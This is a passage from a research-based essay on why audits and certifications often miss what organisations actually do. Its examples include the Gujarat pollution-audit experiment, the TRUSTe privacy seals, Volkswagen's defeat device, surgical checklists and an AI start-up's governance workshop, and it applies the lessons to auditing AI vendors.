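The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes, because every factory in the new system received the random assignment, the fixed fee and the back-checks together, and the accuracy bonus was added for all of them in the second year. Testing each change separately would have required many more factories.

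Reported pollution at factories in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, relative to the earlier trend and to the other factories. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that after a recent back-check, audit firms reported more accurately at factories under the usual system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too.

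Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who received more money without any checks could simply keep it. A factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in business even with back-checks.

Gujarat's regulator later adopted much of the system. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, also reports the 2015 reform. The adoption shows that a regulator considered the system workable, but it does not replicate the study's results. Checking whether auditors across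 the state now report truthfully would require comparing their readings with back-checks again. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

The experiment can also be criticized for comparing the reform with an unusually bad system. When auditors charge less than the cost of taking measurements, almost any serious supervision should help. The 80% reduction is therefore a poor forecast for an industry where most auditors already do the work.

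### Who pays for a factory inspection?

Audits of factories that supply large brands suggest that payment matters elsewhere too, though the measured effect is much smaller. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. In an average audit, the auditors recorded 6.5 violations of the brands' rules on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and safety.

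A comparison of audits of the same factories over time, adjusted for other differences, linked several features of an audit to the number of violations recorded.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team's best-trained member has taken seven more courses | About 1 more |
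| The team's longest-serving member has more years at the company | More, but by less with each extra year |

A postgraduate degree made no clear difference, so training in how to audit seems to matter more than general education. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams. Unannounced audits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

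Auditors reported 0.6 fewer violations, or about 8% fewer, when the factory or its agent paid. This is not directly comparable with the 80% fall in Gujarat, which was in false reports. Still, a smaller effect would make sense, because the auditors all worked for one company, which trained them and had brands to satisfy. The brands also nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had less control than one in Gujarat.

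Nobody rechecked these audits, so a longer list of violations is not necessarily more accurate. A new auditor might record trivial problems that an experienced colleague would sensibly ignore. The brands also did not decide at random who would pay, although managers told the researchers that the decision did not depend on a factory's record. The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so the results on training and returning auditors are less likely to reflect only worse factories getting different teams.

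### A certificate issued three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, according to *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012). Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) put the number at nearly 300. On 20 August, the Italian certification company RINA had issued the factory a certificate for SA8000, Social Accountability International's standard for working conditions, which includes health and safety.

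*Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarises a press report that described barred windows and only one open exit. Many people could not get out, and the certificate was supposed to address that risk, whatever started the fire.

RINA replied that the factory met the standard at the audit about two months before the fire, and that later photographs showed substantially different conditions. A former worker quoted by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' advocacy group, said the factory installed fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. If both statements are true, the auditors may have accurately described a factory that looked different on other days. Exits that were open during an audit could also have been locked afterwards.

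The German retailer KiK, one of the factory's customers, said in a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an independent company had also audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings were left. But if the factory knew when auditors were coming and put out its extinguishers each time, it could have misled them on all four visits. An unannounced back-check ten days after the certification audit would have been a better test of both the factory and RINA's report.

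### The privacy seal that attracted worse websites

TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy certifications to websites, which displayed its seal to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most popular websites. He found that 50 of the 924 certified sites (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones.

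He used measurements by SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. It gave each site a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. When sites offered programs, it installed them on separate virtual computers to look for spyware. It could therefore judge how a site behaved without relying on an auditor.

Benjamin Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more serious limitation is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe applied different standards. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's requirements, so many of the 50 certificates may have been correct by TRUSTe's own rules. If so, they show a means-ends gap, because TRUSTe applied its rules but the seal did not identify sites that visitors could safely trust.

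Certified sites were also more likely to have sign-up forms and downloads, which gave them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But they still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with such features. His explanation is adverse selection, in which the sites with most to hide have the most reason to seek an easily obtained seal, since it may win over many visitors who would otherwise avoid them. Honest, well-known shops gain little from such a seal.

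BBBOnLine, a competing programme, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 certified sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy. That rate was lower than the rate for uncertified sites, but with so few sites the difference could be chance. Its reviews were slow, few sites joined, and it later closed to new applicants. Strict certification may be hard to sell to companies that can buy an easier certificate elsewhere.

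TRUSTe (2006) rejected Benjamin Edelman's findings after an early version of his study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman's findings, because they describe the application process, and he measured what sites did once they had the seal.

### What the authorities found at TRUSTe

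TRUSTe's rules required certified companies to undergo a new review every year. The FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015) alleges that TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. Visitors had no way to notice, because clicking on a seal took them to a page on TRUSTe's own website confirming that the certificate was valid.

That was a gap between policy and practice inside the certifier. The complaint does not show that certified sites were untrustworthy, because a company can protect privacy well in a year when nobody reviews it. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe continued to certify sites that described it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

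TRUSTe agreed to give up $200,000, according to the FTC. The final order, which the FTC (2015) announced that March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

In a later case that came closer to a back-check, New York investigators examined the websites of Roblox and Hasbro and found prohibited tracking software from other companies, according to IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*. Roblox and Hasbro had both used TRUSTe to show that they complied with the national children's privacy law. The state alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of its 32 customers for such software, the law firm Hunton (2017) reported. TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle.

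The investigators could find the trackers because they were still on the websites. A claim about how a company had handled data three years earlier would have been much harder to check.

### Paying, choosing and measuring again

Who pays an auditor matters partly because the payer usually also chooses the auditor. Gujarat used to require factories to change audit firms after three years, but a factory could still choose another lenient firm. Paying auditors from a common pool would not solve this either if factories could still choose their auditors. An independent party has to make the choice, and that party must not lose business when the auditor reports a violation.

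Gujarat's regulator could also decertify dishonest auditors, but the threat meant little while hardly anyone was looking for evidence against them. Even a modest number of back-checks makes them more likely to be caught. If an auditor invents the readings on ten visits and each visit has a one-in-five chance of a back-check, the chance that none of the ten is checked is about 11%.

Looking for statistical traces costs less, but it works only on reports that contain numbers, so it cannot be used on SA8000 certificates or privacy seals. A search for bunching also misses an auditor who invents a realistic spread of results.

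Published bias audits of hiring tools include impact ratios, which have a well-known threshold of 0.80. Suppose someone collected 100 of these ratios and found 40 between 0.80 and 0.85 but only two between 0.75 and 0.80. Auditors might have invented results, vendors might have adjusted their tools until they just passed, or employers might have kept low ratios private. Recalculating the ratios from the original applicant data would expose invented results, which would not reappear, but it would not rule out the other two explanations.

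A back-check also repeats any fault in the original test. If the CV-screening vendor measures at the wrong cut-off, an honest second auditor who follows the same instructions will get the same reassuring ratio. To find the problem, the second auditor has to ask which applicants employers actually invite.

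## What has direct measurement found that documents hid?

In 2013, two Volkswagen diesel cars met the legal emissions limit in a Californian government laboratory but exceeded it many times over on the road. Engineers found the discrepancy by measuring the same pollutants in both settings. Back-checks like those in Gujarat would have missed it if they had only repeated the laboratory test. Researchers have also checked mobile app developers' statements about the data they collect, and hospitals' records of their safety routines, against actual practice.

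### Diesel cars on the road

New cars in the United States have to meet emissions limits in a standard test, in which the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three certified diesel cars on the road. The limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, was 0.07 grams per mile. The West Virginia University team fitted each car with a portable exhaust analyser and drove it over five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways.

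On the five routes, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third generally stayed within the limit, except on hills, where it emitted about ten times as much. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations* identifies the two worst cars as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, and the third as a BMW X5. In the laboratory, both Volkswagens emitted roughly half the limit or less, so the worse of the two emitted about 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

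Some difference between laboratory and road emissions is normal, because real roads have hills and traffic. But the engines were warm during the road tests, which usually lowers emissions, and a scan of each car found no faults. According to MarkLines' *VW and Diesel Emission Crisis (Part 1)*, the readings were too high for driving conditions alone to explain. Volkswagen had installed a "defeat device", software that ran the pollution controls fully only when it detected a test. Because the test is fixed, software can easily distinguish it from an ordinary drive through Los Angeles.

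The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the tests to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) reported that the university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

The team presented its results at a public meeting in San Diego in spring 2014. Environmental Protection Agency officials attended, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*, and the agency then ran its own tests. In September 2015, almost 16 months after the university submitted its report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted using the defeat device. The road tests had shown a large gap but not its cause, and regulators needed that time to rule out innocent explanations.

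A car can also pass the official test and pollute on the road without any cheating. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier European research in which diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the limit on the road. A means-ends gap arises when a manufacturer honestly designs a car for a test that does not resemble driving. The ICCT, which had commissioned the American tests, pooled data from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars (ICCT, 2014). Europe was already preparing to add a road test to its approval procedure at the time.

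### What children's apps send

Google's Designed for Families programme lists children's apps in a special section of its app store. Developers who join agree that their apps comply with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which generally requires a parent's verifiable consent before an app collects personal information from a child under 13. *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) tested whether 5,855 popular free apps in the programme complied.

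The researchers ran each app on a phone with a modified version of Android that recorded what data the app accessed and where it sent it. A program tapped the screen at random for ten minutes. With eight phones, the researchers could test about 1,000 apps a day. Random taps cannot give verifiable parental consent, so the apps had no such consent for any data they sent during the test.

About 57% of the apps potentially violated the law. About 4.8% shared location or contact details without consent, 18.8% sent identifiers to companies whose own terms prohibit use in children's apps, and 40% sent personal information without standard encryption. Most of the apps that sent personal information did so, in at least one version, before the program touched the screen.

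Much of the data went out through other companies' code, which developers had added to show advertisements or count users. Facebook's code, for example, had a setting to mark an app as meant for children, but only 75 of the 1,280 apps that used the code consistently turned the setting on. Changing a setting takes little work, so a shortage of staff is not a convincing explanation. Reyes and colleagues suspect that many developers misunderstood the code they had installed and could not have named every company that received their users' data.

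Certified apps were no better than apps in general. Of 237 apps certified under an official scheme for children's privacy, 24 (10%) sent location or contact details without consent, about twice the rate for all apps. Ten of the 24 came from clients of TRUSTe, the company that New York investigators had accused of failing to scan children's pages. Without TRUSTe's clients, the rate among certified apps falls to 6.6%, close to the overall rate.

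These developers are probably the closest parallel to small AI vendors, although the sample also included apps from large companies such as Disney. Small AI vendors also build on other companies' models and software, and may make promises to customers about that software without checking that they are true.

### Privacy labels

In 2022 Google began requiring Android developers to fill in a "Data Safety" form, which tells users what an app collects and shares. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, ran almost 5,000 apps, compared their behaviour with the forms, and found that 81% of the apps misrepresented what they did. Third-party code was the most common source of the discrepancies, but the developers' own code was responsible in 41% of cases. Among apps that had incomplete forms and asked users for consent, 78.6% ignored the user's answer.

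The 81% probably includes some developers who followed Google's instructions. Google does not require developers to declare data that an app processes only on the phone, but the researchers counted any undeclared access as a discrepancy. They argued that Google's exemptions were loopholes, which may be a fair criticism of Google, but a developer who relies on an exemption has not broken the rule.

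Many mistakes on these forms seem to come from confusion. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden, 2024) found that developers struggled because Google's definition of collected data was abstract or their tools were inadequate. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites a similar study of Apple's labels, in which researchers saw developers misunderstand the terms as they completed the forms.

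The problem persists on newer devices. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset for 20 minutes each. Apple does not let outside software control the headset, so the team built a device that controlled it by imitating a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard. Fifty-eight percent of the apps sent at least one kind of data that their privacy documents did not properly disclose.

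Some studies, such as *PrivPRISM* (2026), compare an app's label with its privacy policy. This takes less work than running the app. It can show that the two documents disagree, but not which is true, and it misses any data that both omit.

Researchers have begun to test AI products in this way. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) describes running chatbot apps, monitoring their network traffic and checking the results against their privacy policies. Because the method covers only what leaves the phone, it would not show whether a vendor's server then passes a patient's questions to another company, or how long the vendor keeps them.

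### Clean hands with and without an observer

Hospitals require staff to clean their hands at specified moments, such as before touching a patient, and usually check compliance by sending someone to the ward to watch. Hagel, Reischke and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance*, tested that method in an intensive care unit in Jena, Germany, where electronic dispensers logged every use of hand disinfectant. In each of the 48 visits analysed, an observer told the nurses that she was there to check hand hygiene and stayed for two hours.

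An observer saw staff clean their hands on 51% of the occasions that required it. The dispensers logged 21 uses an hour while she was in the room, but only eight an hour during the rest of the same shifts. Hagel and colleagues used these figures to estimate that staff complied less than 20% of the time when nobody was watching. The estimate assumes that staff had as many reasons to clean their hands when she was absent as when she was present, and the researchers could not control for differences in workload.

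The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because people know someone is watching. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) found a smaller effect in another German intensive care unit, where the observer recorded 70% compliance with hand antisepsis. The dispensers there logged 3.9 uses per patient per hour during her visits and 2.6 at the same time on other days. Rahe and colleagues treated this as a 24% fall and estimated the true rate at 53%. But a drop from 3.9 to 2.6 is 33%, which would put the true rate at about 47%.

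The improvement began when the observer arrived and ended when she left. The staff evidently knew what to do, so more training would probably not have helped much. Over the years, a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit, while the student observer recorded 70%. Staff may have made more effort for the specialist, although those visits took place at other times.

Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, used infrared cameras in two intensive care rooms in São Paulo. The cameras detected when staff touched a patient or equipment, so the system counted missed occasions for hand cleaning as well as uses of disinfectant. Observers recorded 64.7% compliance, while the system recorded 40.3% when no observer was present. The researchers attributed the difference to the Hawthorne effect,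 although the observers were doctors who concealed what they were checking. Some of the difference could come from the hours covered, since the observers watched for up to 15 minutes a day and the cameras ran day and night.

Other studies have also found large effects of varying size. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that visible observers recorded hand hygiene rates 7 to 16 percentage points higher than hidden observers did in studies before 2009, and 30 to 34 points higher in later studies. A hospital therefore can't correct its own figure by subtracting a standard amount.

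### Ticked boxes in the operating theatre

The surgical safety checklist, which the World Health Organization introduced in 2008, asks the team to confirm certain facts aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital records with video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. A nurse ticked off the 28 items on a computer. Teams completed an average of 89% of the items according to the records, but 47% according to the recordings.

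The true gap in safety checks was smaller than the measured one, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right stage. Staff had checked the anaesthetic machines without saying so. They had also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to be credited for the final stage. The records also left out some completed checks. All 45 teams confirmed the patient's identity before anaesthesia, but the nurse ticked that item in only 39 cases.

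Team introductions are better evidence, because staff have to speak to introduce themselves. The records showed introductions at that stage in 43 of the 45 operations, but the video showed them in three.

The problem also appears outside Copenhagen. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) drew on interviews with 51 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses and found that staff often recorded the checklist as complete when it was not. Hospitals in Colorado had described using the checklist as standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) drew on 854 direct observations from ten hospitals and found that staff often did not comply fully.

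Unreliable records also make it hard to judge whether a rule works. Møller and colleagues describe a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario that reported using the checklist 98% of the time but saw no fall in deaths or complications. If the 98% was accurate, the checklist did not achieve its purpose there, which would be a means-ends gap. If staff were ticking boxes for checks they had not done, the hospitals had a policy-practice gap, and the study provides little evidence about whether the checklist works.

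### Warning, records and independence

These examples suggest that a policy check should be unannounced, measure what people do instead of what they record, and be done by someone with no stake in the result. Some of the checks met only one or two of these conditions.

| Check | Without warning? | Measures the act? | Checker has no stake? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagens in the laboratory | No | Yes | Yes | Within the limit |
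| Volkswagens on the road | Yes | Yes | Yes | Far above the limit |
| Observer in Jena | No | Yes | Partly | 51% compliance |
| Dispensers in Jena, no observer | Partly | Yes | Partly | Under 20% |
| Checklist records in Copenhagen | No | No | No | 89% of items |
| Checklist videos in Copenhagen | No | Yes | Partly | 47% of items |

The Volkswagen case is the strongest evidence for measuring without warning, because the cars passed in the Californian laboratory even though it met the other two conditions. The test callers in New York also gave no warning. An AI vendor that knew which applicant data an auditor would use could tune its tool to do well on that data, even without a defeat device.

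Continuous measurement can partly replace surprise checks. Staff in Jena knew the dispensers were counting, and staff in Copenhagen had agreed in writing to be recorded, but both studies still found a large gap. People seem to stop adjusting their behaviour to equipment that is always there.

The Copenhagen study supports directly measuring what people do, since its records and videos covered the same operations. The hospital studies provide weaker evidence on independence than the Gujarat study, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. Several of the hospital researchers published unflattering results about the hospitals where they worked. They had some stake in their hospital's reputation, but nobody was paying them to produce a good score.

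### What instruments miss or get wrong

The Volkswagen tests were cheap for what they revealed, but other measurements are expensive to set up. In São Paulo, the researchers could afford infrared cameras for only two rooms, and the system had technical problems almost half the time while they were validating it. Apps are cheaper to test because one set of phones can run thousands of them. A vendor's internal work is harder to test this way because every firm organises it differently.

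Monitoring people also intrudes on them. Casaroto and colleagues thought some staff may have avoided wearing electronic badges because they disliked being tracked. In Copenhagen, the researchers switched the recorder off if anyone refused consent. Covert observers avoid the Hawthorne effect, but they have to deceive the people they watch. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* describes giving observers a cover story and limiting their visits to 15 minutes, because staff tend to clean their hands more often when an observer stays longer. In a firm with 40 employees, people would notice a stranger much sooner, and software that logged everything the engineers did could damage the trust a small team depends on.

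Instruments also produce false positives. A hospital visitor can press a dispenser, and an app can send an identifier for a purpose that the law allows. Reyes and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because random tapping misses some of what an app does. That is true of the data flows, but some of the flows they found may be legal, so 57% is not a lower bound on the share of apps that broke the law. Xiong and colleagues' tool found 151 of 157 violations that people had identified by hand, which shows that it misses few violations but not how often it wrongly reports one.

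A large gap does not prove deception either. In 2017 the West Virginia laboratory published tests in which Fiat Chrysler diesels emitted up to 20 times the legal limit, and the company denied cheating, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW Diesel Researchers Release FCA Test Results* (2017). As with Volkswagen, finding the cause required examining the software.

Some policies require things that no instrument can record. The surgical checklist asks the surgeon to review what might go wrong. The videos showed that this happened in 31 of the 45 operations, but not whether anyone thought about the answer. Møller and colleagues tried to measure attention by counting how many people stopped what they were doing during the checklist. On average, 76% did, but people can stop what they are doing without paying attention.

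The CV-screening vendor's risk assessment has the same problem. A log could show that an engineer had the template open for eight minutes, and a reviewer could check whether the text was copied. Neither would show whether the engineer seriously considered that the tool might harm someone. A reviewer could learn more by asking which risks the engineer had ruled out and why, but would then be using judgement instead of measurement.

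## When do written commitments start to change conduct?

Sociologists use the term "recoupling" for the process by which a policy that existed only on paper starts to govern the work. A hospital does this when it finds that its staff rarely clean their hands and gets them to do it more often. The best evidence on when recoupling happens comes from pollution control and employment, where researchers have followed organisations for years after they made a commitment. For AI, there is one small study of a single start-up.

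### A promise that nobody checked

The American chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after several accidents, including the one at Bhopal in India that killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

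King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, rather than the companies' own assessments of their progress. The reports covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and the researchers gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business, so that a large factory would not count as dirty just because it was large.

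When the programme began, members polluted more than comparable non-members, and joining did not help them catch up. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions roughly 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members cut theirs only about two points faster. When King and Lenox measured emissions relative to similar facilities, members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' emissions cuts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed those cuts down.

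The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could truthfully have reported that its pollution had dropped since it joined, and only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme doesn't deserve credit for the drop. The comparison has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve by drawing critics' attention to them.

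The researchers attributed the result to opportunism, meaning that companies gained the reputation without doing the work. But they measured emissions, not whether staff carried out the codes, so they could not distinguish a policy-practice gap from a means-ends gap. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. A company could comply by using less office paper, without reducing its chimney emissions.

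King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where an earlier study had judged self-regulation highly successful. The nuclear operators' association assessed its members rather than relying on self-assessments, and it could report its findings to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of being reported to the regulator may not fully explain the difference.

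By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. That is evidence that the rules changed, but not that members' emissions then fell faster.

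### Being watched and being threatened

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had formally committed to policing their own compliance. Facilities that made this commitment were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. Surveillance of competitors plausibly helps because a firm that spends money on compliance is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to do the same.

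Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. A firm that promises something to make a threat go away already has what it wanted once it signs. This finding need not contradict King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation probably needs sanctions to work, because they meant penalties for breaking a promise rather than threats present when the firm made it.

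Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel therefore doubt that self-regulation can reform struggling organisations, and argue it cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Customers can do some of the monitoring. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that held certificates for ISO management standards. The firms chose how far to comply based on their customers' preferences, customer monitoring, the penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. This supports the earlier prediction that an AI vendor's practice will depend on the evidence its customers request. It also suggests that a supplier without the necessary skills may fail to comply however closely its customers monitor it. The customers who monitor most closely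 may also choose suppliers that already comply, which would make monitoring look more effective than it is.

### Someone whose job it is

Outside pressure still has to reach the people who do the work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared the measures American employers adopt to bring more women and black people into management. The researchers interviewed employers about when each measure began and ended, and matched the answers to the workforce figures employers file with the government every year. The study covered 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, with a median of 25 years of data for each.

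The researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, adjusting for changes in its size, the local labour market and other conditions. The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after an employer adopted a measure.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for diversity | 19% higher | 27% higher | 12% higher |
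| Full-time diversity staff | 11% higher | 13% higher | 14% higher |
| Affirmative action plan with annual goals | 9% higher | No clear change | 4% higher |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | 7% lower | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | 6% higher | No clear change | 8% lower |

The changes were modest in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, white women rose from 23.0% to 26.2% of managers, and black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

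The measures that worked best made a person or group responsible for checking progress. Kalev and colleagues expected this, because people with several goals tend to neglect one that is nobody's main job. Training and ratings, meant to change managers' attitudes or behaviour directly, had much weaker results. Training did more for white women in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for checking progress.

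The CV-screening vendor's bias test already has a named owner, the head of data science, but the finding is little reassurance because that person also has to get releases out on time. The diversity staff in the study had no other job. A committee is a closer comparison, since its members usually have other work, but it includes people from several departments who may notice if one of them lets the matter drop. The average workplace in the study had about 700 employees. A firm with 40 could hardly spare one employee to do this full time, and its committee might consist of the same three people who plan the releases.

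The study also contains evidence about inspection. Federal contractors must write affirmative action plans, but becoming a contractor did not raise the odds for any of the three groups, and the odds for black women fell slightly. In the sample, 7% of contractors had never written a plan. After a workplace's first government compliance review, the odds rose by about 8% for both white women and black men but showed no clear change for black women. Being reviewed apparently mattered more than being subject to the rule. However, the reviews were not randomly assigned, so the reviewed workplaces may have differed in other ways.

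Comparing a workplace with itself over time answers the common objection that employers who always cared more about diversity were the ones who set up committees. But it doesn't account for employers who came to care more about diversity during that time. A new chief executive might set up a committee and start promoting more women in the same year, and the promotions would look like an effect of the committee.

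### What happens when a loose rule becomes strict

Enforcing a neglected rule can be painful even when the rule is sensible. The sociologist Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban US elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the study that made "recoupling" a standard term. The school had long endorsed accountability as an ideal, while teachers ran their classrooms largely as they saw fit. A new principal began to enforce accountability by monitoring teachers, who called the result "turmoil". They lost routines they had relied on, no longer knew what counted as doing the job well, and came to see the principal as the problem.

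Meyer and Rowan explained how an organisation benefits from keeping its rules separate from its work. Hallett later showed that the people who work there also come to depend on that separation. By the time someone enforces a rule, they have formed their working habits without it.

The CV-screening vendor would probably have similar trouble if its chief executive discovered the 22 untested releases and ordered the tests to restart on Monday. The engineers now plan each two-week cycle assuming all ten working days are available. Using three of them for tests would mean delaying the release or leaving out something the sales team may already have promised to a customer. The head of data science might also hear the order as an accusation. An outsider who visited that month would find missed deadlines and resentful staff, and might conclude that the policy was failing even though it had started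 to work.

Staff may object to a rule because it is bad, and they are often the first to know, so turmoil doesn't prove that a policy is working. We also can't tell from one school how often enforcement causes this kind of conflict, or whether a slower introduction would have avoided it. But this case is a reason to expect trouble when a firm moves straight from ignoring a rule to enforcing it without changing anyone's workload.

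### Ninety minutes in an AI start-up

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tried to involve staff before enforcing anything. They worked at a start-up that makes AI products for training and supporting industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related roles. The company already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its AI governance existed mainly in its governance officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. Jarvers was that officer, so he was studying his own work.

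The company's products are not high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones were. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos extracted 14 requirements from the Act and presented them at a workshop in November 2025. The workshop lasted 90 minutes, the most time management thought it could spare. Seven engineers and developers and a product owner attended. In small groups, they wrote down what the team already did about each requirement and what else it could do. They then agreed on how much each proposed action would achieve and how much effort it would take. Afterwards, the governance officer and the chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, and the actions went into the software the team used to manage its other work.

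The researchers reported on three of these actions over the next eight weeks.

| Action | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install software that logs what the AI system does | About 32 hours | Running, and already used to trace errors that customers report |
| Check whether users are told they are dealing with AI | About 2 hours | They already were, so the team only wrote this down |
| Draw diagrams of the system's structure | About 8 hours | Diagrams finished, but developers rated their value beyond compliance as "negligible" |

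Only the logging software changed how the team worked. The team had already wanted it for finding faults and might have installed it anyway, perhaps later. The job nearly ran out of time because of a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because an important customer delivery was due. The system records activity only by customer organisation, while the Act requires some high-risk systems to identify the individuals who check the results.

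Participants favoured requirements that helped users or themselves. They rated formal risk management and technical documentation as a lot of effort for little benefit, because they thought these mainly served auditors. This is a problem for anyone checking a firm from outside, since developers least want to keep the records that outsiders need. The CV-screening vendor's engineers might happily adopt a log that helps them fix crashes but see a dated file of bias tests as paperwork.

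Some participants became more positive about governance, including one who now saw it "less like a necessary evil". But after the workshop, seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. They answered under their own names in a survey run by a colleague whose job was governance, which gave them some reason to answer favorably. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took separate notes, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

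Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos do not claim to have shown a lasting change. They had no comparison group and followed the actions for only eight weeks. They surveyed attitudes before and after the workshop, but did not count how often staff followed a particular rule at either point. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted this in a small AI firm, although a little-known one could exist. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos note that researchers usually interview practitioners about their difficulties and rarely test solutions. Nahar and colleagues did use a comparison group when they tested harm stories, but they measured what participants wrote in one session, not whether the participants' firms changed.

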